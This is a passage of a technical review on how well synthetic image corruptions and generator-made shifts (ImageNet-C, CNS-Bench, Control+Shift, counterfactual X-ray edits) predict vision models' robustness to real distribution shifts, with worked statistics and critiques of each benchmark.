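The weakest match, at 0.270, probably arises because ImageNet-C's brightness perturbation makes images brighter, while night makes them darker and adds headlights and sensor noise. That score is therefore little evidence of whether a synthetic darkening would predict performance at night. The mismatch for fog may arise because real fog hides a faraway car more than a near one, while the synthetic version adds haze to the flat image without accounting for distance.

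The single-weather figures are also uncertain because there are so few models. With 26 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for a correlation of 0.349, and from 0.53 to 0.89 for a correlation of 0.759. The real uncertainty is probably larger because many models share an architecture or feature extractor.

### How a high correlation can hide a lack of transfer

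Agnihotri and colleagues report raw correlations, without adjusting for each model's accuracy on ordinary images. Their models range from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), and newer models tend to do better on every kind of image. An example with four invented models shows how this can affect the correlations. Suppose that a standard model loses 30 points on perturbed images and 10 points on real shifted ones, whatever its accuracy on ordinary images.

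| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy (%) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Accuracy on perturbed images (%) | 33 | 37 | 47 | 63 |
| Accuracy on real shifted images (%) | 49 | 63 | 67 | 81 |
| Effective robustness, perturbed (points) | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Effective robustness, real (points) | −1 | +3 | −3 | +1 |

The raw correlation between the second and third rows is 0.95, but the correlation between the two rows of effective robustness is exactly zero. The perturbation score ranks the four models correctly because it reflects their ordinary accuracy, which is an even better predictor, with a correlation of 0.98. The perturbation score would not help someone choose among models with equal ordinary accuracy.

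It is not known how far this describes the ACDC result. The adjustment requires two more numbers, the correlations a and b of ordinary performance with the synthetic and the real scores. With a raw correlation r, what remains after controlling for ordinary performance is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For r = 0.759, the result is 0.53 if a and b are both 0.7, and almost zero if both are 0.87. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report a or b. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark with 76 segmentation models that also includes the ACDC comparison, reports that models with better ordinary performance tend to score higher on their worst perturbation. General quality therefore probably explains some of the 0.759, but perhaps not all of it.

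The uneven results for single perturbations also suggest that something specific to each perturbation matters in addition to general quality, though the small sample makes this uncertain. If general quality were the only cause, and all the perturbation scores reflected it equally well, synthetic snow and fog should both predict their real counterparts. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but 0.349 for fog.

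The two studies might have reached different results even with the same statistics, because they used different shifts. ACDC's weather changes visibility, contrast and texture, much as ImageNet-C's perturbations do. ImageNetV2 consists of clear photographs of the same classes as ImageNet, and adding noise or blur to ImageNet would not reproduce its shift. Hendrycks and colleagues found that synthetic gains carried over to real blur and renditions, which are more like ACDC in this respect. Segmentation may also respond differently from classification, because a blurred edge can lower the score of a model that labels every pixel without changing a classifier's prediction.

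How useful a perturbation score is therefore depends on the decision. It can help an engineer choose a model for snowy roads from a list of old and new designs. But a researcher who claims that a new training method makes networks robust needs to show effective robustness on both natural and perturbed images.

### Grouping degradations by cause

If resemblance to the real shift matters, test builders need a way to describe what a perturbation resembles. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, classify each degradation by where it arises and by how it looks. They distinguish four sources:

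- the environment, such as fog or rain
- the sensor and optics, such as a lens out of focus
- processing, which covers the camera's internal software, rendering and compression
- transfer and system faults, such as damage to the image data after capture.

Classifying perturbations by both cause and visible effect, such as noise, blur, colour changes or obstruction, gives twelve groups. Visible effect alone is not enough because blur can have different causes. Defocus blur depends on an object's distance, motion blur depends on the exposure time and the direction of movement, and the smoothing in a camera's software is often the same across the image. A network that performs well on synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail on any of these.

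Becker and colleagues also measured how strong the severity levels in existing benchmarks are, using 5,000 COCO photographs. One measure, PSNR, depends on the average squared difference between the original and altered pixels, and lower values mean more damage. Another, LPIPS, compares the two images' features in a neural network, and higher values mean more damage. These are the results for four ImageNet-C perturbations at severity 3, the level that Agnihotri and colleagues used throughout.

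| Perturbation | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 12.3 | 0.311 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.8 | 0.513 |
| Defocus blur | 22.2 | 0.428 |
| JPEG compression | 26.7 | 0.286 |

Severity 3 doesn't mean the same amount of damage for every perturbation, and which perturbation is worst depends on the measure. Fog does the most damage by PSNR but ranks third by LPIPS. The PSNR values also confirm that the saturation levels, which first remove colour and then exaggerate it, are out of order: they are 22.9, 20.8, 22.9, 15.5 and 12.7 from level 1 to level 5.

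They then tested an object detector, YOLOv10, on 59 degradations from three sources. At the same nominal level, ImageNet-C's operations generally reduced the detector's performance more than distortions from image-quality research did. Simulated camera and system faults sometimes caused abrupt failures unlike those from the other two sources, so a test suite without such faults would miss these failures.

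The taxonomy alone does not show which synthetic tests predict real performance, and Becker and colleagues did not test this. Snow and fog would presumably fall into the same group, since both come from the environment and obscure the view, but synthetic snow matched real snow in ACDC far better than synthetic fog matched real fog. PSNR and LPIPS cannot show whether synthetic fog is as thick as real fog, because both need a clean copy of the same picture, which a photograph taken in fog does not have.

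## Shifts made with image generators: realism with an adjustable strength

An image generator could in principle produce the same scene without fog and with a chosen amount of it, whereas a photograph taken in real fog has no clean copy for comparison. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) steers a generator towards named conditions such as snow. *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) takes training and test images from different parts of a generator's range, without naming what changes.

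### Steering a generator towards snow

Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. The seed determines the starting noise, so the same seed and prompt give the same picture. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Match ImageNet. The generator's usual pictures of a hen differ from ImageNet's photographs of hens. Textual inversion reduces the difference by learning a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's images while leaving the generator unchanged. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 68% of the pictures before this step and 74% after it.
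2. Learn the nuisance. For each class and shift, they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights. The training pushes the generator's output for "hen" towards its output for "hen in heavy snow".
3. Set the scale. If θ stands for the original weights, the new weights are θ + s × θ_LoRA. With a weight of 0.50 and an adapter value of 0.02, for example, a scale of s = 2 gives 0.54. They switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the steps, because the early steps fix the layout of the scene.
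4. Filter out pictures that no longer show the class.

The test set covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. This required 1,400 adapters, one for each pair of class and shift, and about 2,000 hours of GPU time. Running each adapter with 50 seeds at six scales from 0 to 2.5 produced 420,000 images.

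### Filtering out lost classes

A strong adapter can change a saxophone so much that nobody would call it one. Earlier test-set builders removed such pictures with CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches the text "A picture of a saxophone". This filter also removes many valid pictures that are hard to recognise, which makes classifiers look more robust than they are.

Dünkel and colleagues used four checks to filter out generated pictures that no longer showed their class. One check compares the picture with the class name, and another compares it with text naming both the class and the shift. The other two compare the picture's CLIP and DINOv2 features with those of the same scene at scale 0. They removed a picture if it failed at least two checks. On pictures that people had labelled, this filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of the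 valid ones. The CLIP text filter caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%.

Fewer than half of the pictures, 192,168, remained after filtering. In a random sample of 300 of these, people found three that did not show the intended class. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be as high as about 3%. The labelled pictures used to assess the filter covered only the snow and cartoon shifts, so its error rates on the other 12 shifts are less certain.

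The filter contains no network trained on ImageNet, which avoids one source of bias. However, it tends to discard pictures whose CLIP or DINOv2 features change most, which could favour classifiers built on those two networks. Those classifiers have the ten lowest relative corruption errors in the benchmark, but they were also trained on far larger datasets than most of the others, so the filter may have little to do with their lead.

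### What the scale means

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, averaged over all shifts, and how often people could clearly identify the shift.

| Scale | Shift clearly visible (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ConvNeXt-B (%) | DeiT3-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no shift | 91 | 93 | 91 |
| 0.5 | not reported | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| 1 | 24 | 89 | 92 | 90 |
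| 1.5 | 49 | 85 | 89 | 88 |
| 2 | 76 | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 72 | 79 | 79 |

At scale 1, people could clearly identify the shift in only a quarter of the pictures, so the lower half of the scale tests very little. Raising the scale also doesn't always strengthen the shift in an individual picture. When the scale rose by 0.5, the CLIP score for how well the picture matched the shift, such as snow or cartoon style, increased in 73% of cases.

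*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) reports a worse problem with Concept Sliders, the method on which the adapters are based. The paper tests several methods on gradually moving the light in a picture from one side to the other, and measures each result as the average brightness of the right half minus that of the left. It counts a series as ordered if the rank correlation between scale and measurement exceeds 0.8. Concept Sliders produced ordered series for 33.5% of 553 prompts, and the paper's own method, which uses this measurement as the training target, did so for 98.9%. Lighting direction is probably harder than snow to learn from text, so the failure rate may not apply to CNS-Bench.

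They also point out that the same scale can have different effects for different attributes, so scale 2 for snow may be a very different amount of change from scale 2 for tattoos. Chen and colleagues solve this by expressing each effect as a fraction of the property's natural variation, but they measure simple properties such as brightness and tint, and there is no equally simple formula for the amount of snow in a picture.

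### Rankings at different scales

For some shifts in CNS-Bench, the ranking of classifiers changes with the scale. Under the painting style, a standard ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale but more at a high one. Under the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if their one-sigma confidence intervals overlap. This is a lenient test for a difference, since two equally good models with independent errors would appear different about one time in six.

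Classifier rankings also changed in a test without a generator, which used ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven levels instead of the usual five. This corruption has no random component. Rankings changed with noisy digits as well. The effect is therefore not limited to generated images, but this test can't show whether the rankings on the generated snow or paintings are correct.

The choice of summary score can also change which model ranks as more robust. Dünkel and colleagues call DeiT3-B, a vision transformer with a modern training procedure, more robust than the convolutional ConvNeXt-B because its mean relative corruption error is lower (61.0 versus 68.6). But ConvNeXt-B is at least as accurate at every scale in the table, and it also does better when they correct for the accuracy expected from its performance at scale 0.

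A graded set also has a failure point for each scene, the lowest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong label:

failure point = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c},

where X(s) is the picture at scale s, f the classifier and c the correct class. Under snow, failures accumulated gradually. Under the cartoon style, many occurred at about 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may begin to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of these errors are debatable, because a picture can be both a drawing of a hen and something that looks like a page from a comic.

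### Training and test sets from one generator

Friedman and Chowers generated pictures with EDM, a diffusion model. They added no randomness after the input, so each input always produces the same picture. The input, called a latent code, is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value. A 32 × 32 colour picture in the style of CIFAR-10 therefore needs 3,072 numbers. They also generated 64 × 64 pictures of ten ImageNet classes.

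They drew the codes for training from one region and those for testing from another. The classes stayed the same. They define the intensity of the shift as

I = 1 − |training region ∩ test region| / |test region|,

so it is 0 if the test region lies wholly inside the training region and rises as more of it lies outside. They varied the regions in three ways:

- In the extend shift, the training region is half of a sphere. The test region includes this half and reaches further around the sphere by a chosen angle.
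- In the overlap shift, the test region is also half of the sphere, but turned by a chosen angle.
- In the truncation shift, they multiply ordinary random codes by a number R, which is below 1 for training and larger for testing. The test codes therefore lie further from the centre.

The formula probably understates the extend shift. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly every random code is almost at right angles to any fixed direction. Friedman and Chowers make a training code by moving a random code halfway towards a fixed direction, so nearly all training codes lie about 45 degrees from it. Extending the region by 20 degrees in the same way puts nearly all test codes at about 55 degrees, where there are hardly any training codes. The two regions overlap, but the training and test pictures come from different parts of them. Other researchers can still reproduce the angle setting.

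They also measured the shift on the pictures themselves, with the nearest-neighbour distance:

distance = (1/M) Σₓ min_y d(x, y).

This measure averages the distance from each test picture to its closest training picture. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as this average distance grew. For example, a network that lost 5 points at one distance would lose about 10 at twice that distance. Random alterations during training made the decline less steep, but accuracy still fell by around 10%.

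Such regularity is unusual, since equal increases in noise or blur seldom cause equal drops in accuracy. Friedman and Chowers do not regard it as a good sign. Two pictures of the same object can have very different pixels, so a robust classifier's accuracy should not depend so closely on distance from the training images.

Accuracy falls on the shifted pictures even though they look much like the training pictures to a person. Friedman and Chowers trained the same small network, ResNet20, on three sets and tested it under the overlap shift. Doubling the number of pictures from the training region made almost no difference, but training on pictures from the generator's whole range removed the loss completely. The shifted pictures are therefore not harder in themselves, and their labels can still be learned. Accuracy recovered because the training pictures were more varied.

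The method's main weakness is that directions in the latent space aren't labelled with the visual features they change, so a researcher can learn that a network fails 20 degrees outside its training region, but not whether the cause is colour, pose or background.

### The generator's own look

A classifier tested on generated snow may react to traces of the generator instead of the snow. In *Control+Shift*, the same generator makes the training and test sets, so its usual traces appear in both. CNS-Bench compares each picture with a generated picture of the same scene at scale 0, so a constant flaw should mostly cancel out. Neither design removes flaws that grow with the strength of the shift. Friedman and Chowers usually left out the ImageNet pictures with R = 1.1, the strongest truncation setting, because they contained obvious artefacts. Milder artefacts may remain at lower settings.

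Images that look synthetic don't always cause errors. *GenSyn10* (2026) took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10's real photographs and tested them on images of the same classes from three generators. The best classifier was right 96.86% of the time, even though the generated images had measurably smoother textures than the photographs. But the generated images had been shrunk from 512 to 32 pixels wide, which probably removed many traces of the generators that would be present at full size.

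One way to look for such traces is to train a second classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) did this with 2,500 real and 2,500 generated medical images per comparison and obtained AUROCs near 50%. The result is encouraging, but a detector trained on more images might find traces that this one missed.

Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's training data can also link a nuisance to other changes. Snow might come with bare trees or a grey sky, for instance, so a classifier's error would not necessarily be due to the snow. They tested the realism of their pictures in two ways, using real images:

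- They trained a ResNet-50 further on an equal mix of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R's artworks rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 2 points.
- They trained another ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object, and compared its accuracy in real and generated weather. It scored 70.3% in real snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog. On the generated weather, it stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5 and remained above the real figures even at the strongest scale.

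The gain on ImageNet-R is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because DeepAugment with AugMix gave a similar gain using distorted photographs that don't look like artworks. ImageNet-R also changes the shape and viewpoint of objects, which CNS-Bench keeps nearly constant by design, so the two sets measure somewhat different shifts.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower scores on OOD-CV to other differences in its photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather may also be too mild. The real fog set has only 24 images, so its result has a margin of error of about 19 points and can't settle the question.

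### Checking generated shifts against real ones

Newer generators edit real photographs more convincingly. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear street scenes from ACDC. Three vision-language models judged whether each result looked convincing and preserved the scene. They accepted images from the best generator about 3.6 times as often as those from the better of two rule-based libraries. Fog was the easiest condition, and night was still difficult. No people judged the images, and two of the judging models came from companies whose generators were being tested.

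*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to search for failures rather than to measure performance along a fixed scale. It changes one named feature at a time, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, then looks for finer features that the failures share. In one driving test, changing that vehicle to blue, green or teal consistently caused errors. This identifies a more specific cause than a direction in latent space does, but the edits do not come in evenly graded strengths.

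Realistic generated images may still be poor predictors of a classifier's performance on real ones. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with chest X-rays and mammograms in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Their generator converts a real image into a latent code, changes one attribute, such as scanner type, and converts the code back into an image, which should leave the patient's anatomy largely the same. They compared the resulting change in each classifier's performance with the change on real images from the other scanner, after matching the mix of diagnoses and, for the X-rays, patients' ages. They also tried five ordinary perturbations at fixed strengths.

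For a change of X-ray scanner, performance changes on generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with those on real images, compared with 0.30 for the best perturbation. This is strong evidence that the generator captures the direction of the shift. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, and the generated images reproduced both changes.

Generated images are less useful for choosing between classifiers. The comparison covered nine networks for each scanner, and Kendall's tau was 0.49. A test that got the direction of change right for both scanners but ranked the nine networks at random would average about 0.53. The high correlation is therefore almost no evidence of which network copes best with a given scanner. On mammograms, the generated images showed the right direction of change in 96% of cases but understated the size of the loss, especially for one scanner.

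Stammel and colleagues trained the generator on images from every scanner in the comparison, including those new to the classifiers. This training did not need diagnostic labels, which are often the expensive part, but someone still had to collect images from the new scanners first.
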